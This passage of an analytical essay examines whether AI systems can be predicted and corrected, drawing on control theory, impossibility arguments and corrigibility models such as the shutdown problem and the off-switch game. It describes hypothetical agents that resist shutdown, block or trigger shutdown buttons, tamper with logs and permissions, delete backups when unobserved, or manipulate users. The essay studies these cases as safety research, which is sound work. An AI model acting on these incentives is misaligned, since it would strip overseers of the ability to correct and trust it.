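| 10 | Below about 0.01 or above about 0.99 |

A system that nearly always switches modes is as predictable as one that hardly ever does, so high switching probabilities are as harmless as low ones. The worst case is p = 0.5, where nobody can guess the next mode better than chance. Even then, if the gap between the two gains is 1.5, the average squared state falls by nearly half at each step, apart from the noise. The gains themselves can be very large. For example, a system with gains of 100 and 101 is easy to stabilise because the controller cancels the part that the two modes share.

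So the less the modes differ in their effects, the more unpredictability people can tolerate here. With a gap of 3, they need to be able to predict the mode fairly well.

The condition is strict about rare events. With a gap of 3 and p = 0.2 it fails, although the state shrinks in four steps out of five, because occasional runs of switches dominate the average. Five switches in a row happen about once in 3,000 sets of five steps and multiply the state by about 80. Counting such runs seems right for an AI system that could do irreversible harm.

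The formula suggests that an operator whose coding agent sometimes goes wrong could reduce the gap between its good and bad modes instead of trying to forecast when it will do so. If the agent can write only to its own folder and the folder has a backup, the two modes differ much less in what they do to the project. Better observation also helps, because a controller that could observe the current mode before acting would cancel the right gain every time, whatever the gap and p.

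Designing the controller still requires considerable advance knowledge, namely that there are two modes and what each one does, whereas Xie and Guo's controller needed no such list.

### Steering chaos

A chaotic system follows fixed rules but amplifies tiny differences so fast that nobody can forecast it far ahead. In *Controlling Chaos* (1990), Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small adjustments can still hold such a system in a regular pattern.

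The logistic map, a standard example, shows how this works. If the current state is x, the next is r × x × (1 − x), and with r = 3.9 the sequence is chaotic. An error of one part in a million in the starting value makes any forecast useless after roughly 30 steps. But if the state exactly equals a particular value, about 0.7436, it stays there for ever. If it is slightly off, the difference grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step.

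The controller waits until the state happens to pass close to that value, then changes r a little. If the state is 0.7476, raising r by 0.04 for one step brings the next state to 0.7435 instead of 0.7359. After that, even smaller changes are enough.

This requires knowing where the resting value is, how fast small deviations from it grow, and how a change in r moves the next state. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke pointed out that people can estimate all of this from past observations, without equations for the system. The controller has to predict only one step ahead, in a small region around the resting value, including how the system will respond to a nudge.

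However, the controller does not act until the state reaches the right region on its own. That is fine for a laboratory experiment in which the uncontrolled behaviour harms nobody, but it would be a poor plan for a system that could do its worst damage before the controller acted.

### Whether language models meet the assumptions

Engineers have begun to describe language models using control theory. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) treats training on human ratings as a control loop, in which the model is the system, the ratings are the signal and the training algorithm is the controller. This description fits loosely, but it isn't enough to apply the theorems, which require measured limits such as L.

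Nobody has a trustworthy value of L for a language model. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) reject earlier methods of analysis partly because those methods assume limits on steepness that are "not verifiable" for opaque models. It isn't even clear how to measure distance between states. For example, two shell commands can differ by one space, yet one deletes a temporary folder and the other deletes the whole project.

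Xie and Guo's condition can hold even in such a case. They note that any bounded function has a steepness, L, of zero in their sense, however erratic it is. If containment limits the damage an agent can do on a given machine to the loss of a day's work, then the damage on that machine is bounded and L is zero. The theorem does not establish whether losing a day's work is acceptable.

Cheng and colleagues measure controllability instead of assuming it. They treat a conversation as a control process, with each prompt as an input and a score of the reply as the output. They sample many opening messages, try many requests from each and record which scores result. A formula gives the number of samples needed. For example, if the possible scores fall into ten bins, 104 samples from one opening are enough to be 95 per cent sure of finding every bin that occurs at least 5 per cent of the time. The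 method requires no knowledge of how the model works.

In one test, three small open models, with three to four billion parameters each, had to write stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, the user's next message gave the requested and achieved scores. Without examples, none of the models could reach the full range of formality within five turns from at least 90 per cent of the openings. With five examples in the first prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not.

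A model that can reach every level of formality may still not produce the level the user asks for. When told that a story was too formal, the models often overshot and made it too informal. Larger models in the Qwen family did better, but even the one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. The user in this test had feedback and could choose the inputs, but response prediction failed because the user could not tell how far a given correction would move the model.

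The results vary so much by task that they support few general conclusions about models. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees hold only for the tested prompts, openings and scoring method. The sampling also ignores outcomes rarer than the chosen threshold. This is reasonable when the concern is formality, but much less so when it is a destructive command that an agent issues once in 1,000 tasks.

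Others apply feedback inside the model. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it generates text by adding a vector to its activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) treat the layers as time steps. The error at each layer is the average difference between the activations for desired and undesired text. They show that common steering methods correct in proportion to this error and so never quite remove it, like the heater that settled at 18.2 °C. They add an integrator, which sums the error over earlier layers, and a term that damps overshoot.

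On 1,000 prompts chosen to test for toxic replies, the share of replies that a classifier judged toxic fell from 4.17 to 0.51 per cent for Gemma2-2B and from 5.80 to 0.72 per cent for Llama3-8B. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by about two points for Gemma2-2B and one point for Llama3-8B. Most of the improvement comes from steering in general, since the best earlier steering method had already brought Gemma2-2B down to 0.68 per cent, and the difference between 0.68 and 0.51 is within the margin of error.

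Nguyen and colleagues also prove that their controller is stable, but the proof assumes a limit on how much each layer can amplify a small change, which is again a bound on steepness. The integrator must also be weak enough for that limit. Their method uses less feedback than its name suggests, because the steering vectors are computed from averages over training prompts and do not depend on how a particular reply is turning out. People had to know in advance that toxicity was the fault to correct and collect examples of text with and without it, but they did not need to predict which prompts would bring it out.

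### Systems that react to the controller

In all these theorems, the system's behaviour doesn't depend on the controller's plans. Xie and Guo's function gives the same result in the same state no matter who is controlling it. The drift in the sampling theorem doesn't depend on when the next check is due, and the two-mode system switches with probability p whatever the controller does. Guo ended *Feedback and Uncertainty* (2019), a lecture to control engineers, by noting that many social, economic and future "intelligent" systems may have objectives of their own. He said such systems may fall outside the traditional frameworks of both control theory and game theory.

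Below Liu's limit, the controller is guaranteed to succeed even against an opponent that picks every response to do as much harm as possible, provided that the opponent responds similarly in similar states. The guarantee fails when a system can respond very differently in two situations that look the same to the controller. For example, a coding agent might delete the backups only on days when it does not expect anyone to read the log. An operator who has seen only days when the agent expected a reader has no observations of a similar state to go by, however long the record.

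The theorems also assume that the controller reads the true state and that its input always takes effect. Both assumptions hold for a thermostat, because the room does not alter the thermometer's reading or disconnect the heater. An agent with access to its own logs and permissions could alter what the controller reads or block its input, and then even very frequent checks would not help. Whether it would have a reason to do so depends on its goals and on what it can foresee about being corrected.

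## Arguments that a more intelligent system can be neither predicted nor controlled

The theorems about feedback do not account for the system's intelligence. Some researchers think that people could neither predict nor control a system much more intelligent than themselves. There is a short proof that people could not predict such a system, but it does not follow that they could not control it.

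### A proof about predicting a smarter system

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as people's inability to foresee, precisely and consistently, which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if they know its final goals. He is talking about action prediction. His proof concerns superintelligence, meaning a system smarter than any person, and goes as follows:

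1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions, by doing whatever they predicted.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
4. By definition nobody is that smart, so the supposition is false.

Step 2 is most plausible for someone predicting without help. A developer who is bad at chess can still predict a chess program's move by running a copy of it on the current position. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. Running a copy still counts as prediction if the copy finishes first, receives the same inputs and can do no harm while it runs. Guaranteeing the same inputs would be very hard for an agent that browses the live web.

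Step 3 works only if the person can predict all of the decisions, or nearly all. Someone can predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster. So the proof does not establish how many decisions people could predict, or which ones, and these might include the decisions that matter most for correction. If a superintelligence halted whenever its operator sent a halt signal, the operator could predict that response every time without becoming any smarter. Yampolskiy accepts that people can make better-than-random statistical predictions and can typically foresee a system's overall behaviour without knowing the steps.

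A system doesn't have to be smarter than people to be unpredictable, either. Yampolskiy quotes the claim that a program less capable than a person overall may still surprise people, because it searches parts of a problem they find hard to explore. Even if the coding agent is a worse programmer than its operator, the operator can't predict its commands but can correct its mistakes. Unpredictability alone doesn't make a system uncontrollable, since a lot of ordinary software is unpredictable and people still control it.

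### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) makes the stronger claim that people can't fully control advanced AI. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. He cites unpredictability as supporting evidence but does not derive uncontrollability from it. His long list of evidence also includes results from ethics, economics and physics.

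He comes closest in a passage on Ashby, where he argues that successful control requires a model of the system, so people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. The first premise relies on a literal reading of the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, but their proof requires only a fixed response to each state of the system. An operator who kills a process whenever it opens a forbidden file has such a response and doesn't need a model of how the program chooses its actions.

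Yampolskiy would need another premise, about correction, to conclude that an unpredictable system is uncontrollable. That premise could be that people can't foresee how the system will react to being corrected, or that it can do irreversible damage before they act. Either may well be true of some superintelligence, but neither follows from the fact that people can't foresee its actions in general.

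He also offers a direct proof that doesn't mention prediction. He distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
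- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a request, and stops at a gym because it believes the passenger could use a workout.

Yampolskiy argues against explicit control with a paradox. If someone orders the AI to disobey, it disobeys whether or not it follows the order. Under delegated control the AI makes the decisions, so people have given control away. He treats the other two kinds of control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

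The paradox shows that nothing can obey every conceivable order. This has nothing to do with intelligence, since a soldier couldn't obey a self-contradictory order either. A system that can't obey such an order can still obey an order to stop, which is what its operator needs.

Yampolskiy's argument from regress is more troubling. It assumes that a controller has to be at least as smart as the thing it controls, so people would need a controlled superintelligence before they could control a superintelligence. He supports this assumption mainly by saying that there seems to be no evidence that a less intelligent agent can keep control of a more intelligent one indefinitely, and that anyone who thinks otherwise has the burden of proof. That is a decent reason for caution, but it doesn't establish his conclusion that no safe design for a superintelligence exists.

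Yampolskiy also argues that a general AI can fail in infinitely many ways, so no number of safety patches can cover them all. This would be decisive if every failure needed its own patch, but one response can cover infinitely many failures, as the coding agent's backup does. This is consistent with the law of requisite variety. Yampolskiy himself recommends that people keep the ability to undo whatever they decide to do about AI.

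### What a weaker chess player can predict

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes what people can and can't know about a smarter system. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about a superhumanly intelligent character, only for his editor to reply that neither he nor anyone else could write it. The entry's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not foresee its exact moves, or they could have played as well as it did. But they knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves.

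A thought experiment on Arbital has a chess player write down, before each of Deep Blue's turns, how likely they think each legal move is. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet they expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If they always gave a 50 per cent chance to the move Deep Blue would choose, RandomBlue would pick that move 20 times in a row only about once in a million games.

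When Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the person should expect to do worse than before, because the program has probably found something they missed. An unlikely move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, so the person should expect to do better.

So we can predict outcomes well without predicting actions, if we know what a system is aiming at and how good it is at getting there. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with Stockfish, a modern chess program. As an AI gets smarter, its exact actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever it was steering towards.

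If people can predict a system's outcomes but not its moves, whether that is reassuring depends on its goal. If they know the goal is good, they can tolerate surprising moves, much as Wiener hoped, and will seldom need to correct anything. If the goal is bad and correction would get in its way, people who try to correct the system are like an amateur playing Deep Blue. They can predict that they will probably fail, but not how. The system's outcomes would be fairly predictable, but it still would not be correctable.

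The comparison with chess is slightly unfair to the amateur, though, because a chess game starts with equal forces. With only a king against a king and queen, the strongest program in the world would lose to any amateur who knew the standard method. Arbital makes a similar exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play. Deep Blue also couldn't affect its own power supply with any move on the board. Containment tries to give people a similar advantage by leaving the system so few options that superior skill doesn't help.

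Probably no one can make the real world closed enough for that. Yampolskiy quotes another Arbital entry, which uses human psychology as an example of a domain with many unknown pathways, where a smarter system might win with a strategy that people wouldn't have recognised in advance as successful. If the system can talk to the person holding the switch, it can act on that person's mind.

### Whether knowing the goal is already a prediction

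The reassuring half of the chess argument relies on people knowing that the system's goal is good. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on AI risk, argue that this knowledge is itself a prediction, because knowing that a system is aligned (that its values match people's) means knowing what kinds of states it will work towards. They conclude that nobody can avoid the problem of prediction by solving alignment.

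Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate the objection that it is enough to know a system's goals. For example, people can know that the next move of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, will bring it closer to winning without being able to predict the move. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output. But they think people still have to predict whether the behaviour tends towards acceptable outcomes, and that appealing to goals doesn't help, however one defines a goal.

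One view is that a goal just summarises how a system behaves, so "rabbits want carrots" means that rabbits tend to eat them. Saying that a system doesn't want to hurt people then means only that it tends not to, which is what people needed to find out. A second view is that a system acquires its goal in training. If engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze, it may learn to solve mazes, or it may learn to like red floors, in which case it might paint every floor red once it had access to paint. People would again have to predict its behaviour to know which it had learned. The third view is that engineers write the goal directly into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this would solve the prediction problem, but they consider it a fantasy for systems trained the way current ones are.

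They seem right that people can't be confident a system is aligned without some outcome prediction, but outcome prediction matters less for correction than for prevention. The robot's owner doesn't need to know beforehand what the robot learned. The owner can see the first red patch, take away the paint and retrain the robot, provided the robot allows it and nothing worse than a red patch can happen in the meantime. So the owner needs response prediction and a bound on the damage, which are both much narrower than a forecast of where the robot's goals will lead.

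Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no reliable method of predicting a highly intelligent system's safety can exist. They assume that no intelligent system can know the outcome of its own deliberation with certainty before it deliberates. A method for predicting the system would have to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could run the method on itself. It would then know the outcome in advance, which contradicts the assumption.

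They acknowledge that they defend the assumption as intuitively plausible but don't prove it. It also rules out only certainty, since people often predict their own decisions with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Someone might also find a predictor that is more complex than the system without being intelligent, or a way to stop the system from running the predictor on itself, though they think neither would be easy.

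A system can also be certain about a limit on its decision without knowing the decision, and the argument doesn't rule this out. For example, if a filter outside an agent blocks every email it tries to send, the agent can know for sure that no amount of deliberation will result in an email.

### The limits-to-control argument

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, who write about AI safety, argue that control would fail even if an AI tried to keep its own effects safe. The AI they describe is machinery that learns and that makes and replaces its own parts without human help. To stay safe, it would have to repeatedly detect what is happening around it, model its environment, simulate how its effects will spread, compare those effects with what humans need, and correct any that are harmful.

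Each step misses something. For example, sensors pick up only some effects, and no model covers everything the sensors pick up. These losses compound, so if each step handled, say, 90 per cent of what reached it, all five together would handle about 59 per cent. The machinery would also need time to inspect its own parts, and in the meantime a small, unnoticed effect could grow into a large one.

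Ellen and Landry next argue that some of the missed effects will happen to help the parts that caused them survive or multiply, and that those parts will become more common. They hold that this selection works on every physical effect the machinery has, while control works only on the few it can measure and act on. Over time, then, the machinery would change its surroundings into conditions that suit it. Electronic hardware tolerates a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than human bodies do, and making chips requires heat above 1,400 °C. Ellen and Landry conclude that such machinery would eventually make the planet uninhabitable for people.

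One critic said that the decisive claim, that evolutionary pressure will overwhelm any attempt at control, seemed more asserted than proven. Ellen answered by restating the inequality between the two sets of effects, and added that anyone who disagrees must first show that the selection is simple enough for the machinery to model. That demand shifts the burden of proof to the critic without proving the claim.

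The criticism looks justified. A controller can still work with fewer signals than there are effects, since one action can cancel many effects. A proof that control is impossible would need a growth rate for uncorrected errors and a threshold beyond which no controller can correct them fast enough, as in the theorems on sampled feedback. The limits-to-control argument includes no derivation of either.

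Another critic replied that an AI that cared about people and planned well would foresee the selection and prevent it, for example by using error-correcting codes to keep its copies faithful. Ellen responded that such codes work one level at a time. Redundant copies can repair a flipped bit in memory, but they can't detect that a network has learned something harmful, since every copy will contain the same fault. This shows that the AI would need other safeguards too, but it doesn't show that those safeguards would fail.

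A third objection is that humanity is also a population of learning parts with no outside controller, so similar reasoning would count against human civilisation too. The argument is also about machinery that no longer needs people. If an AI system relies on people for its electricity and replacement chips, anyone able to withhold those supplies can still correct it.

### Whether one program can check every other

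One argument uses an impossibility proof from computability theory, the study of what programs can and can't compute. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used this result to argue that people can't contain a superintelligence. Yampolskiy reproduces their theorem that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans.

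The proof turns a harm checker into a halting checker. Suppose someone had a program, Harm, that always gave the right answer. Take any program T with any input I, and write a new program P that does two things:

1. Run T on I, in a way that affects nobody.
2. If T finishes, do something harmful.

Harm is a hypothetical procedure that decides whether any given program harms people. The program P harms people exactly when a program T halts on an input I, so running Harm on P would show whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no procedure can do. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that containment is incomputable too, because their definition of containment includes deciding whether a program is harmful.

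Rice's theorem is more general. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves a similar undecidability result for agents that an attacker may have altered.

These proofs are sound, but they concern a checker that must classify every possible program correctly. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that, by the same reasoning, nobody can write a general test for whether a program behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They cite Jaime Sevilla and John Burden's reply that the result does not apply to an AI whose harmful behaviour doesn't depend on running arbitrary programs. Engineers can write programs in a restricted form that is easy to check. A checker can also avoid having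 to solve the halting problem by rejecting every program it can't verify, though it will reject many harmless ones.

Yampolskiy accepts this in theory but doubts it will help in practice. He estimates that about 100 of the 10,000 people at a top machine learning conference attend its safety workshop. Even if each of them were ten times as productive as other researchers, they would have only about a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI. If someone else builds it first, he says, people will have to deal with an arbitrary AI that nobody designed for safety.

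Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding nontrivial properties of every program's behavior, but it doesn't rule out establishing facts about a particular program. An AI that nobody designed to be checkable is still a particular program. Checking it might be hopelessly difficult, as it may be for a large neural network, but that difficulty would come from the system itself and wouldn't follow from the theorem.

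Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a better reason to worry, which is that a highly intelligent system could probably simulate any program. They cite a 2023 paper by Dale Schuurmans that claims this for language models with added memory. They think engineers therefore have to show how to build intelligent systems that lack this ability. But a system that can compute anything can't necessarily take any action it likes. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't send an email without a network connection.

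People can also stop a program without knowing whether it would have stopped by itself. For example, a timer can kill every process after an hour. Even the question of harm becomes decidable with a time limit. Someone can find out whether a program with a fixed input will issue a forbidden command in its first million steps by running it for that many steps in an isolated copy of its environment.

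Both methods can fail. A test in an isolated copy is reliable only if the copy is accurate, and a timer that stops a program after an hour doesn't prevent harm the program does before then. The timer also has to run somewhere the program can't reach. The program's owner needs to know these things in advance, but doesn't need to know what the program will do during the hour.

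## Models of an agent that can foresee being corrected

A thermostat heats a room the same way whether or not its owner plans to unplug it. An AI agent that can read its operator's email may find out that she plans to switch it off at five o'clock. If its task will take until six, it has a reason to try to prevent the shutdown. Her planned correction then affects the agent's behaviour before she carries it out. She does not need to predict nearly everything else the agent will do, but she does need response prediction, which means knowing what the agent will do once it expects her to switch it off.

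Researchers use simplified models to study agents that can foresee being corrected. The agent in such a model assigns each possible outcome a number, called the outcome's utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. "Wants" and "expects" are shorthand for this calculation.

### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that almost any agent of this kind has a reason to resist shutdown, because it usually scores higher if it keeps running. This is true even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. It also has a reason to resist a change of goal, since pursuing a new goal would make it do worse by its current one. Telling the agent that its goal was a mistake doesn't help, because it still scores outcomes by that goal.

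"Corrigibility" (Soares et al., 2015) reduces the problem to a shutdown button and three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The goal is to find a utility function that meets five conditions. The agent must shut down if the programmers press the button, and must have no incentive to prevent the press or to cause it. It must have an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. If the programmers don't press the button, it must pursue its normal task.

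An obvious approach is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will sacrifice some reward to block the button if the shutdown reward is too low, or to get it pressed if that reward is too high. As an invented example, suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and that the programmers will press the button half the time if it does nothing. By giving up 1, the agent can block the button or make sure that someone presses it. It will block the button if the shutdown reward is below 8 and get it pressed if the reward is above 12.

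| Reward for shutting down | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of blocking it | Value of getting it pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 13 | 9 | 15 |

The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 8 and 12. If interfering lowers the agent's payoff by 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2. So the programmers have to forecast quite accurately how much the agent expects to gain by carrying on, and that amount can change while it runs. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and suddenly has much more to lose from shutdown. A reward that is too high may be more dangerous than one that is too low, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm to make the programmers press it.

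Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed avoiding this forecast with a method called utility indifference. Soares and colleagues analyse a variation in which the reward adjusts so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. The agent then won't give up any utility to make a press more or less likely. But it also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, so it won't give up even a tiny amount of utility to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. Armstrong's version avoids that failure, but it still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, which can lead it to take bad gambles.

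In the variation, the agent can also have a strange reason to press the button. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5 on average. If the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, it calculates a value of 10, because it averages only over cases in which the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin lands heads. Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five conditions.

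### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the agent a different reason to leave the switch alone: the person who presses it may know something the agent doesn't. The agent can switch itself off, act without letting the human intervene, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the agent off. The agent's utility is the outcome's value to the human, which the agent is unsure of.

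Suppose the agent thinks its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human is faultless, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore waits, although it thinks the action is probably good.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. She stops a good action with probability 0.6e and allows a bad one with probability 0.4e, so waiting is worth 6 − 10e. Waiting is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

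When the stakes are equal on both sides, an agent that thinks its action is probably good defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Human error rate below which it defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | none |

An agent that is certain its action is worth +10 has no reason to defer to a fallible human, because waiting is worth only 10 − 10e. If the human never errs, the agent neither gains nor loses by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that an agent has an incentive to wait for a rational human if it thinks its action could be either good or bad, and that an agent that is certain of its action's value loses by waiting unless the human is rational.

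Sometimes the agent should not defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the child an off switch. The paper recommends that designers give an agent as much uncertainty as the evidence warrants, since an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one won't be very useful.

In this game, the overseer needs to know how confident the agent will be and how often it thinks she makes mistakes, but she doesn't need to predict which action it will propose or whether that action will be any good. Knowing her real error rate isn't enough, because the agent in the first example will bypass her if it believes she is wrong half the time, even if she never is.

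The result also depends on her being the agent's only source of information about the action's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, learn the answer and then decide. In the example, learning the answer that way would be worth 6 if it were free and reliable, which is more than waiting for a person who sometimes makes mistakes. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that some agents may place no value on learning, and that others may not be guaranteed to learn what people prefer.

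An agent may not always accept correction, even if the human is faultless and the agent shares her goal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an agent with some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and only the agent knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

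| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user should refuse on the old system, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it is worth 2. The average payoff over all four cases is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. So even when the user is perfectly rational, the best possible agent sometimes acts without asking.

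This example is mild, since the worst the agent does without asking is fail to delete some files. But it means that the user can't assume an agent will defer to her just because it shares her goals. Garber and colleagues show that giving the human extra information can also make the best assistant defer less often, though if it can tell her everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to her without doing worse.

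### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent learns a person's values from her actions. People are most likely to need an off switch when they have built the agent wrongly. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) tests whether the off-switch result still holds in that case.

In Carey's game, the agent can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. But in 10 per cent of cases a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent calculates 2 + 52θ. This faulty agent expects to gain either 2 or 54 from the risky option, so it always chooses the risky option.

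Suppose the human sees this and tells the faulty agent to shut down before the loss occurs. Under the agent's formula, no value of θ would make shutting down the better choice, so it can only treat her instruction as one of her occasional mistakes. Teaching it about θ doesn't help, because the fault isn't in θ. The loss of 50 happens in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she does.

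A hard-coded shutdown button fixes this version of the game. The human asks for the safe option and presses the button if the agent takes the risky one. She then gets 1 from a sound agent and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can find a route that avoids the point where the button works, it takes that route and the average is negative again.

Carey notes that a wrong prior (the probabilities the agent starts with) can cause the same problem. In the off-switch example, suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.6 that the action is good, but a bug makes the agent start at 0.95. The human errs one time in ten. A correctly built agent would defer to her and get 5 on average. The faulty agent defers only to people who err less than 5 per cent of the time, so it acts without deferring to her. It expects to get 9 but gets 2 on average.

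Testing the agent's model of the human doesn't always reveal the problem. Carey describes an agent that can't distinguish between two of the human's actions, one of which is better. It predicts her choices perfectly because both actions look the same to it, but when it has to act, it always takes the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the agent will pass the test and then never shut down.

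Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss to make the point, so his game shows that such failures are possible, not how common they would be. It also shows that the off-switch guarantee depends on designers correctly forecasting the agent's beliefs, even in situations they haven't thought of, though they don't have to forecast its actions. Carey says this would take "extreme precision and foresight". He would rather rely on a small shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. Designers would then have to be right about much less, but they would still need to know that the agent had no incentive to remove or avoid the module.

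### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what has to be true for a shutdown instruction to protect people, whatever goes on inside the agent. Their example is a very capable chatbot that its developers trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It could keep a user talking by manipulating her so that she never asks it to stop, or by opening a new chat window when she does. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

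- **Obedience:** if the human asks it to shut down, it does so completely, along with any agents it has created. This must hold even in situations where she would not in fact have asked.
- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that she asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting it continue would be worse on average than stopping it.
- **Caution:** on average, shutting it down does not leave her below a neutral level of utility, which they set at zero.

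The third condition prevents an agent from making itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to switch it off, for instance by taking over an electricity network. If an agent did this, a vigilant human would have no reason to ask it to shut down.

Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent gives the human an expected utility of at least zero. If continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. So she does at least as well as if she had always stopped the agent, and caution ensures that always stopping it would be worth at least zero.

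Under this definition, a person can be vigilant without knowing anything about the agent's plans by shutting it down every time. Carey and Everitt note that knowing more about what the agent will do helps her stay vigilant with fewer shutdown requests. For example, if an operator knows that a coding agent does harm only when it edits database files, she can stop it just before those edits and let it do everything else. If she knows only that it mishandles some kind of file, she may have to stop it before every edit. Better prediction therefore makes an obedient and cautious agent more useful, but she can keep herself safe without being able to predict what it will do.

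Response prediction is still necessary, because expecting an agent to obey means predicting how it will respond. Caution also requires some outcome prediction, since someone has to know what will happen after the agent stops.

Carey and Everitt compare this kind of agent with one that decides for itself when to stop. A chatbot of the second kind might manipulate a user and ignore her instructions, but still stop when it suits her. It could be beneficial, but it would fail her if she came to care about being obeyed. They prove that obedience by the agent and vigilance by people are together equivalent to a form of human control in which the agent leaves people at least as well off as shutting it down would, even if their values and behaviour change, as long as the change doesn't make them less vigilant.

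The conditions are hard to meet in practice, partly because the guarantee of control fails if vigilance lapses even occasionally. To check directly whether a person is vigilant, engineers would also need to know what she really values, and if they knew that, they could build an agent to pursue it. The definition also allows some manipulation, such as an agent that cures cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power. Carey and Everitt stress that shutdown instructability is a property of an agent and a human together, which makes it closer to correctability than to corrigibility. The same chatbot could be shutdown instructable with an attentive user but not with a distracted one.

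### Which shutdown requests have to work

Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) uses a shorter list of requirements that omits the one about building other agents. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* restates this list relative to a set of circumstances, C. The agent must shut down when asked to in C and must not try to prevent such requests in C. Otherwise, it should pursue its goals competently. If the concern is existential catastrophe, C includes only situations in which the agent's actions would cause one.

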